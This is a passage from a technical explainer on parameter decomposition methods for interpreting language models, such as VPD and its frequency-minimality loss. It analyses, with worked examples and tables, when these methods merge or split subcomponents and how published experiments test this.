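After $L$ such steps, the network has run an $L$-layer circuit. Loading and unloading take two more layers. There are $D/d$ choices for each block, so the network can hold $D^2/d^2$ circuits. Each pair of blocks has its own patch of the weight matrix, so circuits share memory neurons but none of the weights between those neurons.

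The codes take up extra neurons. A one-hot code has one neuron per block, of which exactly one is on, while a binary code needs only about as many neurons as the logarithm of the number of blocks. Gibson uses a binary code for the block that only has to silence the others. The block that supplies the bias still needs a one-hot code, because the biases can differ freely from circuit to circuit. The total width is

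$$D + \frac{D}{d} + \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{D}{d} \right\rceil .$$

Before adding the binary code, Gibson tested a similar construction with one layer. It encoded 16,384 random circuits of width 8 in a network of width 1,280.

Bushnaq and colleagues use a much smaller case, with 64 circuits in layers of width 21. This fits eight blocks of one neuron each, although Gibson's formula would then give a width of 19. The two extra neurons don't affect the argument.

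The merger is easier to see with only two memory neurons and four circuits. Let the weights between one layer and the next be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where columns stand for the neuron a circuit starts from and rows for the neuron it goes to. The circuit from the first neuron to the second multiplies its input by 3. If the input is 4, the memory holds (4, 0) and the matrix outputs (8, 12). A bias of −1,000 on the first neuron turns this into (−992, 12), and the ReLU turns that into (0, 12).

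Only the weight 3 mattered. The weights 5 and 1 multiplied zero, and the 2 affected only a number that the ReLU discarded. One could remove these three weights in any combination without changing the result. The natural decomposition therefore has four rank-one matrices, each with a single nonzero entry. But one can also split the matrix by columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

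The first piece now serves two circuits, one that doubles its input and one that triples it, because both read from the same neuron. Splitting by rows also gives two pieces, each of which serves two circuits that write to the same neuron. With eight memory neurons, and leaving aside the codes and biases, the choices are:

| Way of splitting the matrix | Pieces | Circuits per piece | Pieces needed on each input |
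|---|---|---|---|
| Single weights | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Columns (same origin) | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Rows (same target) | 8 | 8 | 1 |

The rank limit prevents further merging, because two columns add up to a rank-one matrix only if one is a multiple of the other, but it can't prevent a single subcomponent from serving eight circuits. Sorting the activations by sign wouldn't reveal the merger, since a memory neuron's activation is never negative after a ReLU.

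Cao and colleagues use the model's activations to choose among a matrix's many possible decompositions. The ping-pong network shows that data and ablation tests may still not be enough to pick one. All three decompositions in the table add up to the original weights, pass every permitted ablation test, and need one piece per input.

In the comments on the post in which Bushnaq and colleagues announced SPD, one reader thought that the method could not split an $n \times m$ matrix into more subcomponents than the larger of $n$ and $m$. According to another comment, the limit is the number of weights, and how many subcomponents SPD finds depends on what the network does with its nonlinearities. In the ping-pong network, 64 pieces, one for each weight, would be a valid decomposition of the eight-by-eight matrix. But nothing pushes SPD to use more than eight, so the first reader's limit could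 still hold in practice.

The construction is artificial because the network is told which circuit to run, whereas a language model has to work this out from the text. Gibson also says that the design doesn't directly extend to several circuits running at once, and the decomposed language model uses many subcomponents at once. However, merging only requires that circuits within the same group don't run at the same time. The example proves that a decomposition can look correct and still contain merged subcomponents, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a trained model.

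### Why the importance-minimality loss doesn't favour a split

The importance-minimality loss charges for every subcomponent at every position where the model needs it. In an appendix, Bushnaq and colleagues compare the charge for a merged subcomponent, with causal importance $g_1$, to the charge for its two halves:

$$\sum_{b,t} g_1^{\,p} \;\le\; \sum_{b,t} \left( g_A^{\,p} + g_B^{\,p} \right)$$

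Splitting the merged piece never lowers the total, because wherever the model needs that piece, it needs at least one of the halves. The total stays the same if the model never needs both halves at once, and goes up if it sometimes does.

Suppose that a merged subcomponent is needed at 1,000 brackets and 800 names, always with a causal importance of 1. If brackets and names never occur at the same position, its penalty is 1,800. Splitting it into one subcomponent for brackets and one for names gives penalties of 1,000 and 800, which add up to the same total. The exponent $p$ doesn't change this, because 1 to any power is 1.

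Now suppose that 20 of these positions involve both a bracket and a name. The total penalty for the separate halves is still 1,800, but the penalty for a merged piece that is needed once at each position is only 1,780. In the example with opposite signs, the merged piece's activation is zero at those 20 positions, so it isn't needed there and its penalty falls to 1,760. Both separate halves are still needed there, because removing only one would leave the other's +1 or −1 uncancelled.

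The other losses described so far don't favour a split either. The halves add up to the same matrix, so the penalty on $\Delta$ doesn't change. The reconstruction losses may even penalise the split. At a bracket, the merged subcomponent has a causal importance of 1, so its mask must also be 1. After a split, the half for names is subject to random and adversarial masks at every bracket. This is harmless if that half outputs exactly zero there, but any leftover activation adds to the reconstruction error. When the two jobs never overlap, the split solution therefore at best matches the merged one's loss, and even slight imperfections could make its loss higher.

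APD's measure of description length has the same gap. In the earlier example, an active rank-one component takes 18 bits to describe whether it performs one computation or several.

When two jobs always occur together, the pressure to merge is stronger, and they don't have to share a direction. Vigouroux and Sharkey saw this in their targeted variant of VPD, which they trained with the reconstruction losses and the importance-minimality loss but without a frequency penalty. When they applied it to the four-layer language model with only the numpy and pandas prompts as targets, it found 77 subcomponents, whereas the full decomposition of the same model uses 1,708 on the same prompts.

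Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that two subcomponents from distinct mechanisms can merge if they are always active together and their inner products with the input stay constant. For example, if those inner products are always 2 and 3, the combined output is always $2U_A + 3U_B$. A single rank-one matrix can produce this vector, even though the sum of the two original matrices has rank two. The merged matrix would behave differently from that sum only on text outside the target data, where the inner products vary, and the targeted method assigns whatever the subcomponents miss there to $\Delta$. They therefore advise choosing target data varied enough to separate the mechanisms of interest.

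## How does a penalty on frequency of use split a subcomponent?

The importance-minimality loss adds the same penalty every time the model needs a subcomponent, so it doesn't favor two subcomponents with one job each over one subcomponent that does both. To break the tie, the penalty per use has to increase with how often the model needs the subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues want a subcomponent that the model needs half of the time to add more to the loss than two subcomponents that it needs a quarter of the time each.

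### The frequency-minimality loss

The penalty that they added is

$$L_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{BT} \sum_{b,\,t} \; \sum_{l,\,c} \left( g^{l}_{b,t,c} \right)^{p} \log_2\!\left( 1 + \sum_{b',\,t'} \left( g^{l}_{b',t',c} \right)^{p} \right).$$

The factor in front of the logarithm is the importance-minimality penalty, which depends on how much the model needs subcomponent $c$ of matrix $l$ at one position. The sum inside the logarithm runs over every position in the batch to measure how often the model needs that subcomponent. It has its own indices, $b'$ and $t'$, because it covers the whole batch for each position in the outer sum. The logarithm grows slowly, by about 1 each time the number of uses doubles. Adding 1 inside it makes it zero for a subcomponent that the model never uses, instead of minus infinity.

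If every causal importance is 0 or 1, the inner sum is simply $s$, the number of positions at which the model needs the subcomponent. Leaving out the division by $BT$, which is the same for all subcomponents, the total charge for one subcomponent is

$$s \log_2(1+s).$$

Take a subcomponent that the model needs at 8 positions, and suppose that it splits into two that the model needs at 4 positions each:

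| Decomposition | Importance-minimality | Frequency-minimality |
|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent, 8 uses | 8 | 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 |
| Two subcomponents, 4 uses each | 8 | 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6 |

In the earlier example of 1,000 brackets and 800 names that never share a position, the importance-minimality penalty was 1,800 whether or not the subcomponent was split. The frequency-minimality penalty is about 19,466 for the merged subcomponent and 17,684 for the two separate ones, or 9% less.

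That saving is close to 1 per use, and the same holds for any roughly even split of a common subcomponent. Each half has half as many uses, so the logarithm falls by about 1. Uneven splits save less:

| How 1,000 uses divide | Reduction in the frequency-minimality charge |
|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 999 |
| 900 and 100 | 468 |
| 990 and 10 | 79 |

Splitting therefore reduces the total penalty only slightly when the second meaning is rare, although most of the reduction in the last row comes from that meaning's 10 uses. The penalty on each of them falls from about 10 to about 3.5.

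The inner sum covers only one batch, which in the main run held 64 texts of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions. If two meanings each occur once in several million positions, they almost never appear in the same batch. The penalty is then no higher for one subcomponent that carries both meanings than for two separate ones, so it can do little to split them. Most of the penalty comes from subcomponents used much more often, since those still in use at the end of the run average about 670 uses per batch.

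### When the two jobs overlap

Two jobs that sometimes occur at the same position make a split more expensive, because both halves then incur a charge where the merged subcomponent would incur one. Bushnaq and colleagues don't calculate how much overlap is too much, but the answer follows from their formulas and settings. They give the frequency penalty half the weight of the importance penalty, so the combined charge for a subcomponent is

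$$s + \tfrac12\, s \log_2(1+s).$$

Suppose the model uses a merged subcomponent at 1,000 positions, and the subcomponent could split evenly into two halves. If the model needs both halves at $k$ of those positions, each half has $(1000+k)/2$ uses. The penalty on the merged subcomponent is 5,984 for every value of $k$.

| Positions that need both halves | Cost of the two halves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,484 |
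| 40 | 5,733 |
| 80 | 5,983 |
| 120 | 6,234 |

Splitting stops reducing the penalty once the two jobs overlap at about 80 positions, or 8% of the total. If the jobs have opposite signs and cancel where they overlap, the limit drops to about 39 positions, because the merged subcomponent isn't needed where they cancel.

A heavier frequency penalty would hardly help. It would increase both the benefit of splitting and the penalty for each extra use, so even with no importance penalty, the limit would rise only from 80 positions to about 95. The limit is also stricter for more common subcomponents, falling from about 11% of positions for a subcomponent with 100 uses to about 6% for one with 10,000.

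In the comments on the post in which Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD, a reader worried that the method depends on circuits being active on few tokens, when the circuits that matter most for safety might be active on many. A team member replied that two subcomponents capture generic attention to the previous token, although the model uses both almost everywhere. The team member conceded that the method would struggle to separate several circuits that are all in use at every position, but argued that separating two frequently used circuits would lower the training loss unless they were perfectly correlated, so the remaining difficulty was optimisation.

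That argument seems right if the two circuits need two rank-one pieces anyway. If each piece contained some of both circuits, both pieces would be in use whenever either circuit was, so separating the circuits would reduce the number of uses. The argument fails if the circuits fit into a single rank-one piece, because then the alternative to two clean pieces is one merged piece. For two independent, equally common circuits, the merged piece has the lower penalty once each circuit is active at more than about 12% of positions, so better optimisation would not separate them.

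### Where the logarithm comes from

Many functions grow slightly faster than linearly. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this one largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best choice. They also offer a theoretical argument, which starts from the limited precision with which computers store numbers.

1. If a computer stores a subcomponent's numbers with $b$ bits each, the stored version differs from the ideal one by an error $\delta$ of about $a_1 2^{-b}$, where $a_1$ is a constant. Each extra bit halves the error.
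2. Where the model doesn't need the subcomponent, the error has no effect. Where it does, the error raises the divergence from the original model's output by some amount, which for small errors is about $a_2 \delta^n$, with $n$ a whole number.
3. Over a batch with $s$ uses, the total damage is therefore about $s\,a_2\,\delta^n$. To keep this below a fixed tolerance $\epsilon$, the precision must satisfy

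$$b > \frac{1}{n} \log_2 s + \text{a constant}.$$

A subcomponent that the model uses more often therefore has to be stored more precisely. If the decomposition reproduces the original output exactly, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so $n$ would ordinarily be 2. A subcomponent used four times as often then needs one more bit for each of its numbers.

Finally, they measure the description length of the model's computation over a whole batch. Each of the $s$ uses adds a description whose length grows with $\log_2 s$, so the total contains a term proportional to $s \log_2 s$. Adding 1 inside the logarithm and replacing the count with powers of the causal importances gives the loss.

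The argument assumes that causal importances are exactly 0 or 1 and that the same small error does about the same damage in every subcomponent, at every position where that subcomponent matters. In real subcomponents, the damage probably varies a great deal. The argument also treats the error as a change in the subcomponent's strength. Such a change is plausibly harmless where the subcomponent isn't needed, because the ablation tests check changes in strength there. But rounding would also slightly rotate the read and write directions, which those tests don't cover.

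The most important assumption is that the description repeats a subcomponent's numbers every time the model uses it. If the description stored each subcomponent once and then referred to it by index, precision would add only about $\log_2 s$ for a subcomponent used $s$ times, not $s \log_2 s$. A merged subcomponent with 1,000 uses would then contribute $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$, while two halves with 500 uses each would contribute about 9 each, or 18 together, so splitting would lengthen the description. The logarithm therefore favours a split only if the aim is a short, self-contained explanation of each position. That is a reasonable aim for someone who studies one prompt at a time, but the precision argument alone doesn't justify choosing it.

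### Settings

Bushnaq and colleagues list the weight of each loss and its value at the last training step. Multiplying the two gives its share of the total loss of 24.62:

| Loss | Weight | Final value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | 0.5 | 0.2419 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.5 | 0.5733 | 0.29 |
| Importance- and frequency-minimality | 0.0002 and 0.0001 | 1,102 (combined) | 0.22 |
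| Penalty on $\Delta$ | 10,000,000 | 0.0000024 | 24.0 |

Training responds to how fast a loss changes rather than to its size, so the contribution of $\Delta$ is less overwhelming than it looks. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, training is not very sensitive to the weight on $\Delta$, which can safely be set too high.

The figure of 1,102 covers both minimality losses because the code computes them together. The model needs about 205 subcomponents at an average position, and each adds at most 1 to the importance-minimality loss, so that loss accounts for at most about 205 of the 1,102. The frequency-minimality loss therefore makes up at least four fifths of the total. Most of the frequency-minimality loss simply penalizes using more subcomponents at a time, and only a small part depends on how the uses are divided.

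The tuning advice from Bushnaq and colleagues fits this. They suggest starting with a frequency weight of about half the importance weight. They warn that raising it also increases the general pressure towards sparsity, so the importance weight may have to come down to compensate. They report that too low a frequency weight tends to produce "fewer, overly polysemantic subcomponents". This is the most direct statement that the penalty works as designed, but it is based on their experience with this language model and a range of toy models, and they give no figures.

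According to the published advice, the settings that need the most tuning are the importance weight and the learning rates for the decomposition and the adversary, not the frequency weight. Batch size also matters, although the advice doesn't mention it in this connection. The logarithm contains a count over the batch, so doubling the batch size adds about 1 to the logarithm for every common subcomponent. With a relative weight of one half, the penalty on each use then rises by about 0.5. Someone who copied the published weights but used a much larger batch would get a sparser decomposition.

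Both losses use the same exponent $p$, which falls during training and so also changes what counts as frequent use. For a subcomponent with a causal importance of 0.1 at 1,000 positions, the inner sum is only 10 at the start of training and about 400 by the end, so the penalty becomes something like a true count of uses only late in training. The exponent falls linearly and doesn't drop below 1 until step 250,000 of 400,000. Once it does, a single importance of 1 gets a smaller penalty than two importances of 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend leaving this schedule alone and tuning the loss weights instead.

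A split also requires an unused subcomponent to take over one of the two meanings. They advise starting with no more than about twice as many subcomponents as the model turns out to need. Their main run started with almost four times as many as were still in use at the end, so a lack of spare subcomponents probably didn't prevent splitting.

Cao and colleagues used the same penalty when they ran VPD for comparison on single weight matrices from three larger models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They combine the two minimality losses into one sum, in which each use carries a penalty of $1 + \lambda \log_2(1+s)$. They found that the penalty was often too weak or too strong, which left components active almost everywhere or hardly ever. For some variants of VPD, they therefore added a controller that raises the overall weight of the penalty when too many components are active and lowers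 it when too few are. Because the controller adjusts both losses together and $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5 throughout, these runs don't isolate the effect of the frequency part.

### Splitting a mechanism that has one meaning

The formula uses only causal importances, so it accounts for how often the model needs a subcomponent but not for what the subcomponent does or whether its uses are related. The penalty could therefore split a mechanism that has a single meaning, as a thought experiment shows.

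Suppose a subcomponent responds to the names of the twelve months and writes a direction that means "a month has just been named". Later layers use this direction only to predict that a number will follow. Suppose also that each month has its own input direction, at right angles to the others, and that the subcomponent's read direction is the sum of all twelve. It can then split into twelve subcomponents with the same write direction, each of which reads one month. At "January", the subcomponents for the other eleven months output exactly zero, so removing any combination of them has no effect.

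If each month occurs 100 times in a batch, the frequency-minimality penalty is about 12,276 for the single subcomponent and 7,990 in total for the twelve, a reduction of 35%. The importance-minimality penalty is 1,200 either way, because the months never share a position. Splitting a bisemantic subcomponent that is used 600 times for each of its two meanings would reduce the frequency-minimality penalty by only about 10%, because it splits into just two parts.

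Whether the twelve-way split is a mistake depends on the purpose of the decomposition. Each of the twelve pieces contains less machinery than the original, so it is simpler by Bushnaq and colleagues' standard, and the original read direction does combine twelve separate readings. But the single subcomponent played one causal role, and an interpreter who saw twelve pieces would have to rediscover that the model treats all months alike. The single subcomponent was already monosemantic under the definition given earlier, which requires that a further split not improve the explanation.

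The causal importances can be identical for the months and for an unrelated pair such as brackets and names. The two cases differ only in how later layers use the output.

This qualifies Bushnaq and colleagues' claim in their announcement that VPD doesn't seem to suffer from feature splitting, "either in principle or in practice". Feature splitting is the tendency of sparse autoencoders and similar methods to divide one general feature into many narrow ones when they have a larger dictionary. How often it occurs in practice has to be measured. *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the argument in principle with a network that applies one linear transformation. A transcoder will learn ever sparser approximations of the transformation as its dictionary grows, without limit. APD should find a single component however many it has available,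 because its components have to add up to the original weights and a larger, sparser set would not.

The twelve subcomponents for the months add up to the original. The argument rules out a split when inputs spread over all directions, including those between the axes, because a piece made for one input then also responds to its neighbours. It doesn't rule out a split when the inputs fall into groups with independent directions. A subcomponent can split exactly in this way into at most as many pieces as its inputs have independent directions. The limit is 768 pieces if the inputs lie in a 768-dimensional space, and two if they lie in a plane, however many different inputs the plane contains.

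Splits also depend on the data, as Vigouroux and Sharkey found with their targeted variant. If January were the only month mentioned in the training text, the single subcomponent would have one kind of use, and splitting it would not lower the penalty. A decomposition trained with the frequency penalty therefore describes both the model's weights and how often the model uses them in different ways in a particular collection of text.

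### What the reconstruction losses prevent

Without the reconstruction losses, the frequency penalty would keep splitting subcomponents until each had a single use, as in the lookup table described earlier. Under these losses, a piece can have few uses only if it does not harm the reconstruction on any other input.

An even split lowers the frequency-minimality penalty by about 1 per use. The published weight on that penalty is 0.0001, so the split takes about 0.0001 per use off the total loss. If it also raised the divergence, averaged over the two reconstruction losses, by more than that at the same positions, the total loss would go up. The final divergences were 0.24 and 0.57 per position, thousands of times larger. Even a slightly imperfect split would therefore raise the total loss, whether the subcomponent is bisemantic or coherent. The penalty may leave many bisemantic subcomponents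 intact, wherever the two kinds of input can't be told apart almost perfectly.

Months in a real model are unlikely to have completely separate directions. They probably share one that stands for months in general, and this offers some protection. Let January be (1, 0.1) and July be (1, −0.1), and let the subcomponent read (1, 0), the part they have in common. The only split within these two dimensions that makes each half ignore the other month is

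$$(1, 0) = (0.5,\, 5) + (0.5,\, -5).$$

The halves are large and nearly cancel, as in the earlier split of almost opposite inputs, so removing either one could badly distort the output on other text. The shared direction therefore makes the split unfavorable, unless other text hardly varies in the direction that separates January from July.

The mechanisms most at risk of being split are those that collect inputs from unrelated directions and treat them alike. A subcomponent that responds to anything that can end a sentence might be one, since a full stop, a question mark and a line break may have little in common until the model combines them. Such a subcomponent is also the hardest to distinguish from one with several unrelated functions.

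The reconstruction losses can reject a decomposition that is sound at the level of larger components. VPD tests each rank-one subcomponent separately, so two unneeded subcomponents get two independent masks. If both belong to one rank-two component, a fair test would have to remove them by the same amount. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that independent masks make the test stricter than necessary and say they don't know whether this causes substantial problems.

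### Grouping the pieces again

To recover mechanisms that span several matrices or have a higher rank, Bushnaq and colleagues group the finished subcomponents in a separate step. A group counts as needed wherever any of its members has a causal importance above 0.01. The best grouping minimises a description length much like the one that motivated APD:

$$L_{\text{MDL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \left( \log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i \right)$$

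Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of positions that need group $i$, and $r_i$ is the group's rank, summed over all its matrices. As before, $\log_2 k$ is the number of bits needed to name a group, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to its contents.

The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It usually picks one of the few merges that lower the objective most, with some randomness so that an early choice doesn't commit it to a poor solution. It continues until a single group remains, then returns to the point where further merging began to raise the objective.

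To calculate the effect of a merge, the procedure needs the number of positions that use the merged group, meaning positions that need either of the two. The paper's formula for this uses a symbol that it has defined as the number of positions that need both, which looks like a slip in the notation. The rule that the paper derives for choosing $\alpha$ is correct only with the first meaning. For two rank-one subcomponents with equally many uses, the rule is to merge if

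$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

where $q$ is the proportion of one subcomponent's uses that coincide with a use of the other. If the two never occur together, $q$ is zero, and no positive $\alpha$ justifies a merge.

This result depends on a simplifying assumption that the rank of a merged group is the sum of the ranks of its parts. That is true of most pairs, but not of two halves that the frequency penalty has just separated. Those halves add up to the rank-one matrix they came from, so their combined rank is 1, not the assumed 2.

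Bushnaq and colleagues' cost formula lets us check this case, which they don't examine. Our example has two halves with 500 uses each and no overlap, 10,000 groups in all, and an $\alpha$ of 10, chosen only for illustration. The last column gives the same costs for halves that overlap at 20 of the 1,000 positions.

| Grouping | Cost without overlap | Cost with 20 overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate halves | 23,288 | 23,754 |
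| Merged, with ranks added (rank 2) | 33,288 | 33,288 |
| Merged, with the true rank (rank 1) | 23,288 | 23,288 |

If the ranks of the two halves are added, merging appears to add far too many bits, and the halves stay apart. If the true rank is used, merging adds no bits if the halves never overlap, and removes about 23 bits at every position where they do. Merging also leaves one fewer group, which slightly shortens the index of every other group, so the total number of bits falls even without overlap. With the true rank, the formula would therefore rejoin the two halves.

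The method's two stages measure simplicity in conflicting ways. The frequency penalty on a use is higher when the subcomponent has many other uses, while the clustering penalty for each use of a rank-one group is the same however often the group is used. Only the approximation about ranks prevents the second stage from rejoining what the first split. A more exact treatment of rank would rejoin the pieces whether or not their uses are related, though this would be an improvement for the twelve month subcomponents. So far the conflict has had little practical effect, because Bushnaq and colleagues found most subcomponents interpretable without grouping and seldom used the clusters in their analyses.

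## What do the experiments on a language model show?

Bushnaq and colleagues do not report the most direct test of the frequency penalty, which would be to decompose the same model with and without the penalty and count the subcomponents that have several meanings. They ran VPD with four different numbers of subcomponents, five random starting points, an extra loss on the model's intermediate activations, and no adversarial loss, but never with only the frequency penalty removed. They thank Param Luhadiya for exploratory work on the penalty but give no results from it. They posted another version of the paper in October 2026, and its table of contents lists no such test either.

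A fair comparison would also have to keep sparsity equal, since sparsity alone might otherwise explain any difference in the number of meanings. Removing the penalty weakens the general pressure to use few subcomponents, so the run without it would need a higher importance weight to compensate. The published experiments show how coherent the subcomponents are with the penalty on, but not how much of that coherence the penalty produced.

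### Intruder detection

In intruder detection, a language model gets four passages that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The task is easier when the four passages have more in common. For subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues counted a passage as activating if the subcomponent's causal importance was high enough, and they chose intruders with a similar density of activations.

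The experiments compared the subcomponents with transcoders, which replace an MLP using a large dictionary of units called latents. In a per-layer transcoder, each latent affects one layer, while in a cross-layer transcoder it can write to several. Researchers can train either kind locally, to match each MLP's output, or end to end, to match the whole model's predictions.

The subcomponents scored about as well as locally trained transcoders and better than transcoders trained end to end. This result depends on ignoring causal importances below 0.1, which drastically improved the subcomponents' scores. The group justifies the cutoff on the grounds that the model predicts text almost equally well without the subcomponents below it. The prediction loss is 2.95 with the cutoff and 2.94 when every subcomponent with a causal importance above zero is kept.

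That small difference could still include the effect of losing some weak second meanings. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents each had a second role at one token in 10,000, and removing that role raised the prediction loss at those tokens by 0.1. Removing all 1,000 roles would then raise the average loss by only 0.01. The cutoff probably removes mostly noise, but the remaining passages make the subcomponent's behaviour look more uniform than it is.

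Bisemantic units can also do well on this test. Suppose an ideal judge recognises every kind of passage and picks the one that matches no other. If a unit responds equally often to brackets and women's names, its four passages split two and two in 37.5% of cases and are all of the same kind in another 12.5%. In both cases only the intruder is unmatched, so the judge finds it. In the remaining 50% the split is three to one, and the judge must guess between the intruder and the unit's one unmatched passage. It would be right 75% of the time overall. If the second meaning accounts for only 5% of the unit's activations, the judge would be right about 91% of the time.

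Real judges are less reliable, so a bisemantic unit could easily outscore a unit with one vague meaning. An average over many units is an even weaker guide to how many are bisemantic. A more informative test would compare the score when all four passages come from one side of zero with the score when they come from both sides. A much higher score with one-sided passages would indicate that the two sides respond to different things, though ablation would be needed to tell whether the unit has two separate functions or represents a single contrast.

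### More capacity and feature splitting

To test for feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the main run's 38,912 subcomponents. All four runs used between about 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, counting those that activated at least once per million tokens, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. The transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all of their dictionary entries, whatever the dictionary's size. The group saw the same pattern in toy models and in a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

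This count is hard to reconcile with the 9,972 subcomponents in use in the main run. Those subcomponents all had an average causal importance above one in a million, and causal importance never exceeds 1, so each one must also activate at least once per million tokens. The lower count may cover only the MLP matrices, the part the transcoders replace, or it may leave out weak activations. The trend is flat whichever explanation is right.

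A flat count of used subcomponents is good evidence that VPD doesn't keep producing narrower ones when it has room for them. It isn't evidence against the opposite error, merging unrelated meanings into one subcomponent, because a method that merged pairs of meanings would also stop at a fixed number. However, an overall shortage of subcomponents is an unlikely cause of merging, since even the smallest run started with 19,456, nearly three times as many as it used.

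In a second test, the group looked for units in a small decomposition that had more than one counterpart in a larger one. Two units matched if the cosine similarity between their output directions was above 0.5. For both methods the larger version had eight times the capacity:

| Method | Smaller version | Larger version | Units with several matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | 4,000 latents | 32,000 latents | 57.0% |
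| VPD | Half the main run | Four times the main run | 2.7% |

The percentages are less comparable than they look, because separate VPD runs often find different directions. Between runs that differ only in their random starting point, a subcomponent's write direction has an average similarity of about 0.48 to that of its closest counterpart, just under the threshold for a match. Many subcomponents may therefore have no match, which also lowers the number with several matches. Thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 reportedly gave qualitatively similar results, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

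The 2.7% figure is also evidence about what the frequency penalty did. When a subcomponent splits along its read direction, both halves keep the same write direction. If both runs had made that split, each half in the smaller run would match both halves in the larger run and so count as having several matches. The low figure suggests either that such splits are rare in the MLP down matrices, where the group compared write directions, or that the halves' write directions diverge during training. It also suggests that VPD seldom divides one mechanism into many pieces with the same output, as in the example of the twelve months.

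### How well the needed subcomponents reproduce the model

If the subcomponents marked as needed are the ones the model uses, it should predict text almost as well with those alone. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the prediction loss, which is lower for better predictions, under several kinds of mask. They also converted each loss into training progress, the percentage of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

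| What stays in the model | Prediction loss | Equivalent training progress |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed ones, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with causal importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Only those with causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

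The gap between losses of 2.94 and 2.71 is larger than it looks, because the original model had reached 2.94 after about an eighth of its training. The loss is lower when random fractions of the unneeded subcomponents stay in than when all of them are removed. So some of the "unneeded" subcomponents evidently still help a little, and a list of the places where a subcomponent is needed doesn't cover everything it does.

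An adversarial search over a batch of 128 texts exposes larger errors. The divergence from the original output is 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Removing every weight matrix gives a divergence of about 67, so the longest searches reach more than half that level. The group doesn't want complete robustness, for the reasons given earlier, but thinks much more robustness is achievable.

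These failures matter here because nearly everything known about a subcomponent's meaning starts from its causal importances. If the importances omit a minor role, the examples an interpreter reads will omit it too. But the failures don't identify any particular subcomponent as bisemantic, since the adversary adjusts tens of thousands of masks together. And good reconstruction wouldn't show that each subcomponent has only one meaning, because a merged subcomponent can reproduce the output as well as its two halves.

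VPD lost less predictive accuracy than locally trained transcoders with the same number of active units. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders also trained end to end, but those transcoders did well only on the kind of input they had trained on. They did 3 to 20 times worse if they had trained on the original model's activations and then received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders, or vice versa. VPD's losses stayed fairly constant, which suggests that it depends less on later components compensating for the errors of earlier ones.

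### Agreement between random seeds

If a model has one natural set of parts, decompositions that start from different random seeds should produce the same parts. For each unit in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar unit in another run, then averaged the similarities. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| What they compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
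| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained end to end | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained end to end | 0.35 |
| Transcoder, trained locally | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained locally | 0.61 |

The score for whole subcomponents is low partly because it is a stricter measure. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of two similarities:

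$$\cos\left(UV^\top,\; U'V'^\top\right) = \cos(U, U')\,\cos(V, V')$$

Two subcomponents that score 0.53 for agreement between their read directions, and the same between their write directions, therefore score only 0.28 as wholes. The scores for single directions are fairer to compare with those of transcoders. On these, VPD scores slightly higher than transcoders trained end to end but much lower than those trained locally.

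Merging alone would not explain such a low score. If one run had a subcomponent for brackets and names and another split it into two equal halves with the same write direction, either half would still have a similarity of about 0.71 to the whole. The runs must also differ in other ways. The group doubts that there has to be a single correct decomposition, since a network may allow many equally faithful ones.

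Repeating the decomposition with different random seeds could help show where a bisemantic subcomponent comes from. If the network itself stores brackets and names in opposite directions, most runs should pair them. The pairing might change from run to run if it is an accident of the decomposition. The reported averages don't distinguish these cases, because they cover all subcomponents and don't track individual bisemantic ones across runs.

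### The "princess" circuit

One mixed subcomponent lies on a path that Bushnaq and colleagues traced in detail. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of subcomponents are needed for the whole prompt, so the group computed new causal importances that keep only what this one prediction requires. With adversarial masks as part of the procedure, 150 subcomponents remained. Two main pathways lead to "her":

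1. From "princess", information passes through the up and down matrices of the first layer's MLP, then through the value and output matrices of the fourth layer's attention block, which carries it forward to "lost". Without the last subcomponent on this path, the model's top prediction changes to "his".
2. At "lost", subcomponents in the third layer's MLP respond to the verb and make an object pronoun more likely.

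The mixed subcomponent, in the first layer's down matrix, seems to respond to scientific contexts as well as to women and female names. The path still makes sense because the subcomponent's neighbours have clearer roles.

The same prompt shows how misleading a neat circuit can be. When the group computed the importances without random or adversarial masks, only six subcomponents remained, and these correspond almost exactly to the main steps of the two pathways. The mixed one is among them. The table gives the probability of "her" with each set, where the adversary takes four steps:

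| Subcomponents kept | Others removed in proportion to causal importance | Others masked at random | Others masked by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
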